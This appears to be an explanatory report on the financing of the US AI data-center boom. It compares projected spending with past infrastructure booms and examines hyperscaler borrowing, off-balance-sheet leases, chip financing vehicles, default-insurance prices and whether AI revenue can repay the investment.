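The AI figure in the ranking is a projection for 2025 to 2032. It begins with the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts of power. In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that for every 1.2 watts the campus uses, 1 watt reaches the computers and the rest goes on cooling and other losses. That leaves about 167 megawatts, enough for roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's chips at 142 kilowatts each. At about $4 million a rack, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other equipment brings the total for computing to $5.6 billion. Adding $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure gives $8.2 billion. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, so:

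$8.2 billion × 5 = $41 billion per gigawatt

Van Nieuwerburgh then estimates that American companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032:

183 × $41 billion ≈ $7.5 trillion

The projected total is higher, at $10.3 trillion, because it includes money spent by 2032 on another 118 gigawatts that will open later. By subtraction, spending on those later projects is about $2.8 trillion, more than half of what they would cost at the same price per gigawatt. The $10.3 trillion total averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year over eight years, or 3.63% of projected GDP.

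The result has changed with each version of the paper:

| Version | Gigawatts | Total spending | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | up to 200 | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| September 2026 | 183 by 2032, and 118 later | $10.3 trillion | 3.63% |
| Later working paper | 188 by 2032 | nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

The cost per campus was the same in March and September, so the increase came from the number of projects and the timing of their spending. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied announced and planned capacity by the cost and spread the result over eight years. The September total is higher, even though fewer gigawatts open by 2032, because it also includes unfinished projects. The later version has slightly more completed capacity but a lower total, which suggests it assigns less spending to unfinished projects, unless the cost per gigawatt has changed.

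The cost per gigawatt is uncertain. The Daily Star reports that analysts at Bernstein use $36 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it at $60 billion to $80 billion. The 183 gigawatts alone would therefore cost between $6.6 trillion and $14.6 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is near the bottom of the range. The lower figures are probably safer, because Huang sells most of the chips and benefits from high expectations. However, the estimates may not all count the same equipment.

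### Greenstein's objection

In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, the economist Greenstein (2026) accepts that data centers will need huge investment but thinks nearly 3% of GDP is unlikely. The 3.2% in the latest version comes from a scenario built from a consulting firm's data on thousands of planned and actual projects. Greenstein distinguishes a scenario, which gives the result of a set of assumptions, from a forecast, which has to allow for rising prices, material shortages and local political opposition, and give the odds of several outcomes. Greenstein considers it plausible that companies will build half of the 3.2%, and still finds Van Nieuwerburgh's work on how to finance such a boom useful.

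The distinction matters because far more projects are planned than are under way. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh compared the possible 200 gigawatts with about 50 installed and 36 under construction. Developers can announce a data center long before they have a power connection, a tenant or a loan, and some apply in several places for a campus they intend to build only once.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 average households. At that rate, the scenario's 183 gigawatts would use as much as 155 million households, more than the United States has. Utilities would need to supply this electricity within a few years, but new transmission lines often take longer than that to get permits.

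Spending so far gives Greenstein some support, but half may turn out to be too low. US spending on AI data centers is between Furman's figures for the third quarter of 2026 of 1.3% of GDP, which is the excess over the old trend, and 2.5%, which includes ordinary office equipment. It may therefore already have reached 1.6%, half of Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.2%.

Suppose spending was 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and is 2% in 2026. To average 3.2% over the eight years, it would have to average about 3.7% from 2027 to 2032:

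(8 × 3.2% − 1.2% − 2%) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.7%

That is nearly double the 2026 share, sustained for six years. For Greenstein's half, the same calculation gives 1.6%, so spending would have to fall slightly as a share of GDP and then hold steady. The August forecast for the hyperscalers implies US spending of perhaps 1.7% to 2.2% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, not counting other companies' data centers. If the analysts are right, the result will probably fall between Greenstein's figure and Van Nieuwerburgh's.

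### Ranking the booms

An average depends heavily on the years it covers. Van Nieuwerburgh's 26 years for the railroads include two slumps, while his eight years for AI contain only the expected boom. Ulmer's figures for the eight years from 1870 to 1877 average $239 million a year, about 3% of a GDP of $7 billion to $8 billion, even though that period includes the crash of 1873. Fishlow's correction would raise that share. Over equal periods, then, actual railroad spending was about the same share of GDP as the latest projection for AI.

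The order also changes if we multiply each average by its number of years. The result shows how much of one year's GDP the country put into each boom in total. These are Van Nieuwerburgh's own averages, with the latest version for AI:

| Boom | Average share of GDP | Years | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 26 | 62% |
| Highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 18 | 29% |
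| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.2% | 8 | 26% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 21 | 23% |
| Telecom, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 8 | 6% |

By this measure, the railroads are far ahead, and AI is in the same range as highways and electrification. The total is also a better guide to what the country is left with, although much of the railroad track lasted for generations, while AI chips wear out or become outdated in a few years.

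Ranking by yearly share is most useful for judging whether the economy can build so much so fast. Greenstein's first reaction to the 3% figure was that it would require "a massive redirection of material and labor". The railroads are evidence that the United States has managed a redirection of that size before, and for a year or two a larger one. But railroad crews did most of their work in the country, while about three-quarters of the money for data centers and their equipment goes to imports. The strain on American workers is therefore smaller than the share suggests, and foreign chip factories and the domestic power grid are more likely than labor to limit the pace.

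The ranking is a poor guide to whether a boom will end in a crash. Highway building took a larger share of GDP than telecom did but caused no financial crisis, because taxes paid for it. The railroads went through three financial crashes in 25 years while remaining essential to the economy. The immediate problem in 1873 was Cooke's use of deposits repayable on demand to build a railroad that would take years to earn anything.

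## Financial disclosures and credit markets: who pays for the buildout

Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on a data center that turns out to be worth only $4 billion. The first paid with its own profits, so its shareholders are $6 billion poorer, but it has no debt to repay and can carry on. The second put in $1 billion and borrowed $9 billion. Its owners lose their $1 billion, its lenders lose $5 billion, and the lenders may then refuse credit to businesses unrelated to data centers. Both projects add the same amount to capex and to Slok's measure of data-center spending as a share of GDP. Debt was also much of the reason the housing bust did more damage than the telecom bust, so the damage from an AI bust would depend partly on how the $646 billion is financed.

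### From operating cash to borrowing

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. The hyperscalers used to have so much free cash flow that they hardly needed to borrow. Fortune (2026) reported in March that operating cash was still paying for much of the buildout, but borrowing was already growing. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the big American technology companies sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of them maturing in more than five years.

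Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The Apollo note of 28 July showed that analysts had raised their capex forecasts, but had raised their forecasts of operating cash flow for the next five years by less. Forecasts of free cash flow therefore fell, even though analysts thought the underlying businesses were doing better.

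Credit-rating agencies expect the shortfall to last. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for all of the six largest hyperscalers (Slok's five plus SpaceX), with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes that revenue will grow faster and capex will grow more slowly in 2028.

At the start of December the rating agency Moody's put a figure on the gap. It expects the five companies and CoreWeave, a smaller and heavily indebted firm that rents out AI computing, to spend $800 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the year to June the six had $644 billion of cash flow left after dividends:

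$800 billion − $644 billion = $156 billion

The companies' own cash would cover about four-fifths of the spending. The gap may be smaller, because the cash figure is for an earlier period and cash flow has been growing, but companies that buy back shares have less cash for building. This boom still relies far less on borrowing than the railroad and housing booms did, but that is changing quickly, since Moody's expects capex to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

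The companies behind the average also differ widely. In February, Moody's gave Microsoft its highest rating, Aaa, and gave Oracle Baa2. Oracle's rating is six grades below Alphabet's Aa2 and only two above "junk", debt that agencies consider speculative.

In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the last grade above junk. Oracle now has almost no room to borrow more without risking a junk rating, while Microsoft and Alphabet could keep borrowing for years without alarming lenders.

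The companies' borrowing already makes up a large part of the bond market. In *AI and Financial Stability*, Slok (2026) counted $140 billion of net AI-related bond sales by highly rated companies in the first part of 2026, compared with $146 billion for all other highly rated companies. By October, AI-related debt sales for the year had reached $466 billion, according to 金融界's *华尔街正在给AI债务“上保险”！科技巨头违约保护成本集体攀升* (2026).

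### Moody's lease report

Bonds appear on a company's balance sheet, its official list of what it owns and owes. Many of the hyperscalers' promises to pay rent do not. Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), dated 23 February, adds up what the five companies had agreed to pay in future rent at the end of 2025:

| Type of lease | $ billion |
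|---|---|
| Operating leases already running | 202 |
| Finance leases already running | 105 |
| Leases not yet commenced | 662 |
| Total | 969 |

Total lease commitments had doubled in a year to $969 billion, and commitments for leases that had not yet started had almost tripled, from $231 billion to $662 billion. The other $307 billion is for leases already running, and some of the leases are for other kinds of property, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*, describes the whole $969 billion as data centers that companies have yet to build.

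Under US accounting rules, a lease becomes a liability when the landlord hands over the property. Until then the tenant reports it only in the notes to its accounts. Alphabet's notes for the third quarter of 2025, for example, listed $42.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $23.9 billion a quarter earlier. These leases would start between 2025 and 2031 and run for one to 25 years. David Gonzales, one of the two Moody's analysts behind the report, told Lichtenberg that the companies had not yet received what they would be paying for, so they had not dodged a liability.

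Moody's calculated that the $662 billion equals 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, its own measure of what they owe, which includes leases already running. That implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. But the comparison overstates the leases, as Moody's acknowledges in an endnote, because the $662 billion is a plain sum of future payments. Accountants discount them, since a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. At a 5% interest rate, rent of $100 million a year for 15 years totals $1.5 billion but counts as a debt of only about $1.04 billion. The same reduction would cut the $662 billion to roughly $460 billion, or 78% of adjusted debt.

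Even so, the leases will add a great deal to the companies' debts as the data centers open. A tenant also has less flexibility than an owner, because it can't sell the data center or borrow against it.

### Short leases and residual value guarantees

American data-center leases used to last 10 to 15 years. The computing equipment inside an AI data center lasts only four to six years, and hyperscalers now want leases of about that length, with options to renew. A landlord who has borrowed billions for a specialized building can't safely rely on a four-year lease, so the tenant often provides a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed sum, the tenant pays the difference.

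Meta, for example, agreed to rent its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for four years from 2029 for about $12.3 billion, and can renew for up to 20 years in total. It also guaranteed the property's value for the first 16 years of operation, up to a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta leaves when the threshold is $25 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion, it owes the $10 billion difference, but it owes nothing if the campus is worth $26 billion. Meta would owe the maximum of about $28 billion only if the property became worthless at the start of the guarantee.

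Two accounting tests keep most of this off the balance sheet. A company counts rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean more than 70% likely. It counts a payment under the guarantee only if the payment is "probable", which requires that the lease will probably end. If Meta thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing, it counts neither the renewal rent nor a guarantee payment, even though it must either renew or leave. If it stays for 20 years at the same rent, it will pay about $61 billion, and if it leaves after four, it may owe billions under the guarantee. At the end of 2025 Meta judged payments under the guarantee not probable and recorded no liability for them.

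The rating agencies disagree about how much this matters. *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), an article in the bond-market magazine IFR, reports that Beignet Investor, a vehicle Meta owns jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, raised $27.3 billion of debt for the Louisiana site. S&P, which Beignet hired to assess the deal, does not count the guarantee toward Meta's debt, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics". Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but said it had been "especially challenging" to judge whether the vehicle belonged on Meta's balance sheet.

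S&P's reasoning is sound as long as the appraisal remains accurate. But Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing fell, which would also reduce what anyone else would pay for the campus. An appraisal made during a boom is therefore weak evidence of the campus's value after such a fall.

### Why the leases can't be added to the $646 billion

News articles have often set the $662 billion beside Slok's $646 billion. Slok's figure is one year of capex, while the $662 billion covers lease payments over as long as 25 years, so adding them would be meaningless. If companies paid the $662 billion evenly over 15 years, it would come to $44 billion a year, or 0.14% of GDP.

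Adding them would also count some spending twice. When a finance lease begins, Microsoft includes its full value in capex, so a lease counted in the $662 billion today may be counted again in Microsoft's capex in 2028. And rent covers more than construction, since the landlord has to pay interest and make a profit.

The same problems affect the larger totals from later in the year. By September, Moody's counted about $2.8 trillion of commitments outside the five companies' balance sheets, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). Leases not yet begun made up more than $1 trillion, promises to buy goods and services $1.57 trillion, and guarantees $137 billion. Much of the $1.57 trillion is for chips and other equipment that will become capex on delivery.

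Morgan Stanley reached a similar total for the five companies plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Google alone had $707 billion of purchase commitments, up from $72.5 billion in 2025. The timing of the payments is unclear, and the companies might renegotiate some of the commitments, but suppliers and developers already borrow against them. A developer with a signed lease from a highly rated tenant can raise a loan and start building years before the tenant pays any rent, which leaves the lenders exposed if the tenant later tries to withdraw.

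### The chip financing for Anthropic

In June 2026 Apollo and another investment firm, Blackstone, completed a financing of about $35 billion for chips that Anthropic will use. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own these chips and borrow against them. It buys the chips with debt and its owners' money, leases them to Anthropic, and repays the debt from the lease payments. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) puts the computing capacity at one gigawatt, at sites run by Fluidstack.

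Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, also guarantees most of the debt. Quartz (2026) and The Paypers, a payments news site, give these terms:

| Class of debt | $ billion | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes, and investors who specialize in loans against assets bought the A2 notes. The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes because they rank lower for repayment and have no guarantee.

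Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle still owes $26 billion on the A notes and $4 billion on the B notes, and the used chips sell for $15 billion. The vehicle's owners lose everything first. The $15 billion goes to the A holders, so the B holders lose their whole $4 billion. Broadcom then pays the A holders the missing $11 billion, so the A holders lose money only if Broadcom can't pay.

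This example follows Quartz, which reports, as does Capacity, that Broadcom must cover the full outstanding balance on the A notes. The Paypers describes the backing as a promise to cover interest payments, which would leave the A holders with much more risk. Even a full guarantee is risky, because Broadcom might have to pay when it could least afford to. A slump in AI that bankrupted Anthropic would also reduce Broadcom's chip sales and the resale value of the chips.

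None of the five hyperscalers owns these chips, so the $35 billion is not included in their capex or in Slok's 2%. Here the ratio leaves out the spending that relies most on borrowing.

### Apollo's interest and Slok's case to the European Central Bank

Apollo and Blackstone led the financing for the Anthropic deal, and Apollo's Atlas SP Partners unit set up the vehicle. Private Equity Wire also names Apollo among the long-term investors that took part. Other investors took about half of the debt. The deal is part of a much larger lending business. *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street's Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026) describes Apollo as a rival to banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. Apollo gains if investors, borrowers and regulators regard such lending as safe.

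This interest matters more for the paper Slok gave to the European Central Bank in June, the month of the Anthropic deal, than for the February chart book, because in the paper he assesses the safety of AI lending. He also suggested in it that regulators should examine public markets at least as closely as private ones. The paper names Apollo as his employer but does not discuss Apollo's loans.

Slok argued that this boom has steadier funding than the technology boom of the late 1990s, which relied largely on shares and short-term bank credit. Much more of the money now comes from pension funds, insurers and government investment funds, which don't need it back for decades. They can hold loans through a slump, whereas a bank may have to sell assets at any price if its depositors all withdraw their money at once. Slok cited research that insurers help steady prices in downturns, and concluded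 that a correction would probably be slower and more orderly than earlier ones.

The point about withdrawals is good. Jay Cooke's bank failed in 1873 because it had lent depositors' money to a railroad, and a pension fund would not have failed in the same way. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) gives some independent support. Arun, an analyst who had warned that too much data-center debt would fall due at once, now thinks this danger has receded because developers have sold bonds instead. But Arun still sees a mismatch between how long the assets and the debts last.

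Slok gives the example of a data center with a 20-year life and a pension fund with a 20-year horizon. The building may last 20 years, but about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment that lasts four to six years. That mismatch is a problem for his argument because a long investment horizon does not protect a lender whose collateral has become obsolete.

The comparison with the 1990s also weakens Slok's argument in one respect. He calls stock-market funding fragile, and it did dry up in 2001, but shareholders can lose money without anyone defaulting. Long-term debt is a safer way to fund a boom than short-term bank loans, but it makes defaults more likely when it replaces shares.

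Slok also wrote that loans guaranteed by a hyperscaler carry the same underlying risk as the company's bonds, with the added protection of land and chips. Whether the risk is the same depends on the terms of the guarantee. Meta must repay its bonds in full, but its residual value guarantee pays out only under certain conditions, up to a cap that falls over time.

### Hidden leverage

Van Nieuwerburgh sees more risk in the same deals. Moving a data center into a separate vehicle lets the vehicle borrow much more against it than the hyperscaler would, while the hyperscaler's own debts still look small. Suppose a company owns a $10 billion campus and has borrowed $2 billion against it. If the campus loses 30% of its value, it is still worth $7 billion, which is enough to cover the loan. A vehicle that had borrowed $9 billion against the same campus would be $2 billion short, and either its lenders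 would take that loss or the tenant would pay it under a guarantee.

In the March slide deck *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds that the arrangement helps hyperscalers keep their high credit ratings and share prices. It also ties many lenders to the same few tenants. A pension fund might own a hyperscaler's bonds, a share of a building the company rents and a loan to one of its suppliers, and think of them as separate investments. All three could lose value if that company cut its AI plans.

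Nobody has a reliable total for this lending. An analysis for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, estimates private credit for AI infrastructure at about $200 billion. Private credit means loans from investment firms and insurers, which disclose much less than companies that sell bonds to the public. The analysis also found that backing from suppliers, such as Broadcom's guarantee, can't be measured reliably. This limits Slok's reassurance, because his paper gives no figure for how much of the AI boom long-term investors are financing.

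### Rating agencies' warnings

Rating agencies' warnings became more specific during the year. Fitch named the sector as a risk in March, Moody's pointed to individual companies' borrowing in July, and S&P followed, according to the Korean report *묻지마식 AI 설비투자에 신평사들 경고 수위 '격상'* (이, 2026).

S&P's report forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers will spend more than $7 trillion on capex by 2030. 鲍 reports in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* that S&P complained that none of the six publishes figures for its return on AI investment, although the ratings depend heavily on those returns. S&P therefore assumes that the companies know what they are doing and that the investments will pay off. It also set debt limits for each company. Amazon's AA rating could come under pressure around 2027 if profits don't rise or capex doesn't slow, though losing it would be embarrassing rather than dangerous. Another downgrade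 of Oracle would turn about $117 billion of its bonds into junk, which many funds aren't allowed to hold.

S&P was also concerned about the links between the companies' finances. A chipmaker may guarantee a loan to an AI developer that rents from a hyperscaler, so one default could reach several firms that looked independent. In October, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026) quoted Mark Habib of S&P as saying it was "safe to assume" there was more debt "that we are not seeing". But he saw no need to change any ratings.

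The rating agencies' calm, like their warnings, is open to doubt. Borrowers pay for most ratings, and the agencies gave high grades to many of the mortgage bonds that failed in 2008. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cites a report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying for Anthropic and OpenAI to receive investment-grade ratings once they list on the stock market. The magazine says one important difference from 2008 is that thousands of people have already pointed out the risks.

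In its December forecast, Moody's judged that most of the big technology companies can carry more debt. It expects more of the risk to move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers, 金融界 reports.

### The price of insuring AI debt

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. At a price of 1.5% a year, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $150,000 annually. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40% of their face value, the seller pays $6 million. The price also gives a rough estimate of the risk of default:

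1.5% ÷ 60% lost in a default = 2.5% a year

The real risk is usually lower than this, because sellers want a profit for taking it.

The cost of insuring American technology companies' debt reached a record in mid-October, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) names CoreWeave and Oracle among the companies that worried investors. Average weekly trading in swaps on seven companies, including Oracle, Meta and Broadcom, rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by 金融界.

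Swap prices can reach a record even if investors don't expect these companies to default. Banks that have lent to a company often buy swaps to limit their exposure, so heavy borrowing increases demand for swaps even if the borrower is healthy. The earlier prices also came from a much thinner market. Still, investors were paying more for protection while S&P left its ratings unchanged, and the debt of CoreWeave and similar firms had fallen to what Jones calls increasingly stressed levels.

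Higher borrowing costs can slow the boom even if no one defaults. In July, Slok (2026) wrote in *The Market Is Asking Questions* that these costs might rise until the next data center was no longer worth building. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that an October debt sale of that size for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway had to offer wary lenders high interest rates.

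Such pressure would affect the weakest borrowers first, and most of them are outside Slok's five companies. Oracle is the exception, but its planned capex of $90 billion to $95 billion is only about 0.3% of GDP. Lenders could therefore stop financing CoreWeave, the smaller developers and even Oracle while hyperscaler capex stayed above 2% of GDP.

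## Revenue and demand: whether the spending can pay for itself

Slok's 2% of GDP counts capital spending, so an empty data center adds as much to it as a full one. Whether the companies recover the money depends on what customers pay to use the computers, what the computers cost to run and how many years they last, none of which the 2% measures.

### The yearly cost of $646 billion

A simple illustration gives an idea of the revenue needed. Suppose that all $646 billion goes into data centers, two-thirds for equipment that lasts five years and one-third for buildings that last twenty, and that investors want a 10% return. Depreciation is the value that assets lose each year as they wear out or become outdated. The yearly costs are:

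equipment: $431 billion ÷ 5 = $86 billion

buildings: $215 billion ÷ 20 = $11 billion

return: 10% × $646 billion = $65 billion

Depreciation of $97 billion plus the return comes to $162 billion a year, before electricity, staff and repairs. If these running costs take 30 cents of every dollar of revenue, the companies need about $231 billion of revenue a year from this one year's investment. They now seem likely to spend $820 billion in 2026, which would raise the $162 billion to $205 billion.

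The result depends heavily on how long the chips last:

| Life of equipment | Depreciation, $ billion | Return, $ billion | First-year total, $ billion | Level yearly payment, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 154 | 65 | 219 | 198 |
| 5 years | 97 | 65 | 162 | 139 |
| 8 years | 65 | 65 | 129 | 106 |

The simple sum applies the 10% return to the full cost every year, even though investors get some of their money back each year. The last column corrects this by using a level payment, which, like a mortgage, repays the whole cost with 10% interest over the life of each asset. By either method, shortening the life of the chips from eight years to three adds about $90 billion a year, more than investors' entire return.

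Each year's spending also adds to the depreciation from earlier years. If the companies spent $646 billion every year on the same mix of five-year equipment and twenty-year buildings, annual depreciation would reach about $485 billion by the fifth year.

Nobody yet knows how long AI chips will earn money. Some fail, and others can become uneconomic while they still work, because newer chips do the same job with less electricity. An owner with a limited power supply may replace working chips to get more computing from the same power supply. But when computing is scarce, customers will rent old chips they would otherwise ignore.

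Companies estimate the server lifetimes they use in their accounts, and their estimates differ. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. A longer assumed life raises reported profit now by spreading the cost over more years, but it doesn't change the cash spent. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume a four-year life for servers and a required return of 15%. They apply both assumptions to all AI capital, which makes the yearly cost 40% of the investment, or $258 billion on $646 billion. That is probably too high, because buildings last longer than servers.

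### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

The best evidence on AI revenue comes from Anthropic, which had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third-quarter results, and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, adds computing spending. The first-quarter costs and loss below were calculated by subtraction.

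| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Computing and infrastructure, $ billion | Operating profit or loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

Third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year, though few companies keep up that pace for long. The operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, and without them the company would have made an operating profit.

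Prices are also falling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. Customers can therefore use much more computing without paying proportionately more, so usage is a poor substitute for revenue in a payback calculation.

OpenAI is smaller than Anthropic by revenue and much less profitable. It told investors that third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts the operating loss at about $10.9 billion, so OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue. Revenue from business customers doubled in the quarter, but the company "remains far off from profitability",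 according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The press got OpenAI's figures from people with access to them, whereas Anthropic is legally responsible for the figures in its prospectus. However, no auditor has yet checked Anthropic's third-quarter figures.

The two developers together had revenue of about $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. They do not keep all of it. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

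### AI revenue at the cloud companies

The hyperscalers earn money from AI partly by renting computers to AI developers. In mid-2026 cloud revenue was growing by 37% a year at Amazon, 43% at Microsoft's Azure and 82% at Google, according to the venture investor Tunguz. These rates cover all cloud computing, not only AI. For AI and the chips it designs itself, Amazon reports annualized revenue of more than $50 billion. Tunguz uses $13 billion for Microsoft, but Microsoft announced that figure in January 2025 and it is badly out of date.

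A figure for AI sales would mean little for Meta, which uses AI mainly to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Any gain from AI appears as advertising revenue, mixed with gains that would have happened anyway. Google has the same problem with its search engine. Comparing capex with AI sales alone therefore understates the return on both companies' spending.

Adding up every company's AI revenue has the opposite problem, because it can count the same money twice. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. If a bank pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic pays Amazon 58 cents of it, the two companies together report $1.58 of AI revenue, although the bank has paid only $1. Tunguz estimates current AI revenue at $100 billion to $200 billion a year across cloud providers and developers, which may include some double counting.

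Tunguz calculates that annual AI revenue must reach $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion by 2030 to support the industry's new debt. The estimate assumes $4 trillion of new debt from a worldwide buildout costing about $5 trillion. Interest at 6.5% to 7.5% would be $260 billion to $300 billion a year. Lenders like operating profit to be three times interest, so borrowers would need $800 billion to $900 billion of profit. Tunguz assumes that 60% to 70% of revenue becomes profit.

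That last assumption is generous, because gross margins leave out the cost of research and sales. But profit of three times the interest bill is well above break-even, so the two choices push the answer in opposite directions. The illustration above gives a similar result. It put the yearly cost at a quarter of the investment, which for $5 trillion is $1.25 trillion before running costs. To reach revenue on that scale from $150 billion in five years, AI revenue would have to grow by 55% a year. Google's cloud business is growing faster than that, while Amazon's and Microsoft's are growing more slowly.

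### Signed orders

Cloud companies often cite their signed orders as evidence of future demand, and many of the largest orders come from AI developers. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including at least $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. According to Sacra, about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031.

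Anthropic's own customers have promised far less. Its signed orders for future service were worth $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than one quarter's revenue. Most customers pay by usage, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. But much of Anthropic's computing bill is fixed. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company can't cancel 70%, by value, of the $630 billion of contracts listed in the first version of the prospectus. The exceptions include a contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

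Computing payments of $447.5 billion before 2031 average about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year, so it must grow by more than half to cover the average payment, before salaries. That looks easy if revenue keeps growing at its current rate. Investors have been assuming much more growth than that. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate.

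When Anthropic orders from a cloud company, it thus commits to payments based on a forecast of its own sales. That commitment is firmer than an analyst's forecast, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September and has since raised more. But if Anthropic's customers stopped buying, that money would cover only the first year or two of the payments.

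### The argument over demand

Optimists point out that AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted and that computing capacity is in short supply. The Anthropic prospectus supports both claims. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. If there were a glut, short-term prices would normally be lower, because owners of idle computers would accept almost any offer.

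*Monitoring the AI Trade* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026) shows a consensus forecast from July in which the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft surges by 2028. But S&P, as the previous section noted, expects no recovery until 2029.

The economist Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard accepts both observations but doubts they settle the matter. In a note of 21 May, excerpted in the blog post *Dario Perkins on the AI capex debate* (Perkins, 2026), he argues that much of the revenue is "revenue recycling" among AI companies. Hyperscalers invest in developers, which promise to spend heavily on the hyperscalers' clouds. The hyperscalers then report these promises as orders and record a profit when their stakes rise in value. Developers and hyperscalers also account for much of the increase in demand for computing, so a shortage of computers is weak evidence that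 anyone else wants them. Perkins thinks the boom can't last unless a much larger share of revenue comes from ordinary businesses and consumers.

### Following $5 billion around a circle

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how this works. In April 2026 Amazon committed a further $25 billion of investment in Anthropic, $5 billion of it up front, according to InterCapital. Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon. Suppose it spends the $5 billion there:

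1. Amazon pays $5 billion for Anthropic shares. This is an investment, so it doesn't reduce Amazon's profit.
2. Anthropic pays Amazon $5 billion for computing, and Amazon reports $5 billion of cloud revenue.
3. Amazon has its cash back, minus the cost of running the computers, and still owns the shares.

Amazon's cloud revenue has grown by $5 billion, but no money has come from outside Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon has in effect swapped computing for Anthropic shares, which is a good trade if Anthropic does well. If Anthropic fails, Amazon will have supplied $5 billion worth of computing and received nothing of value in return.

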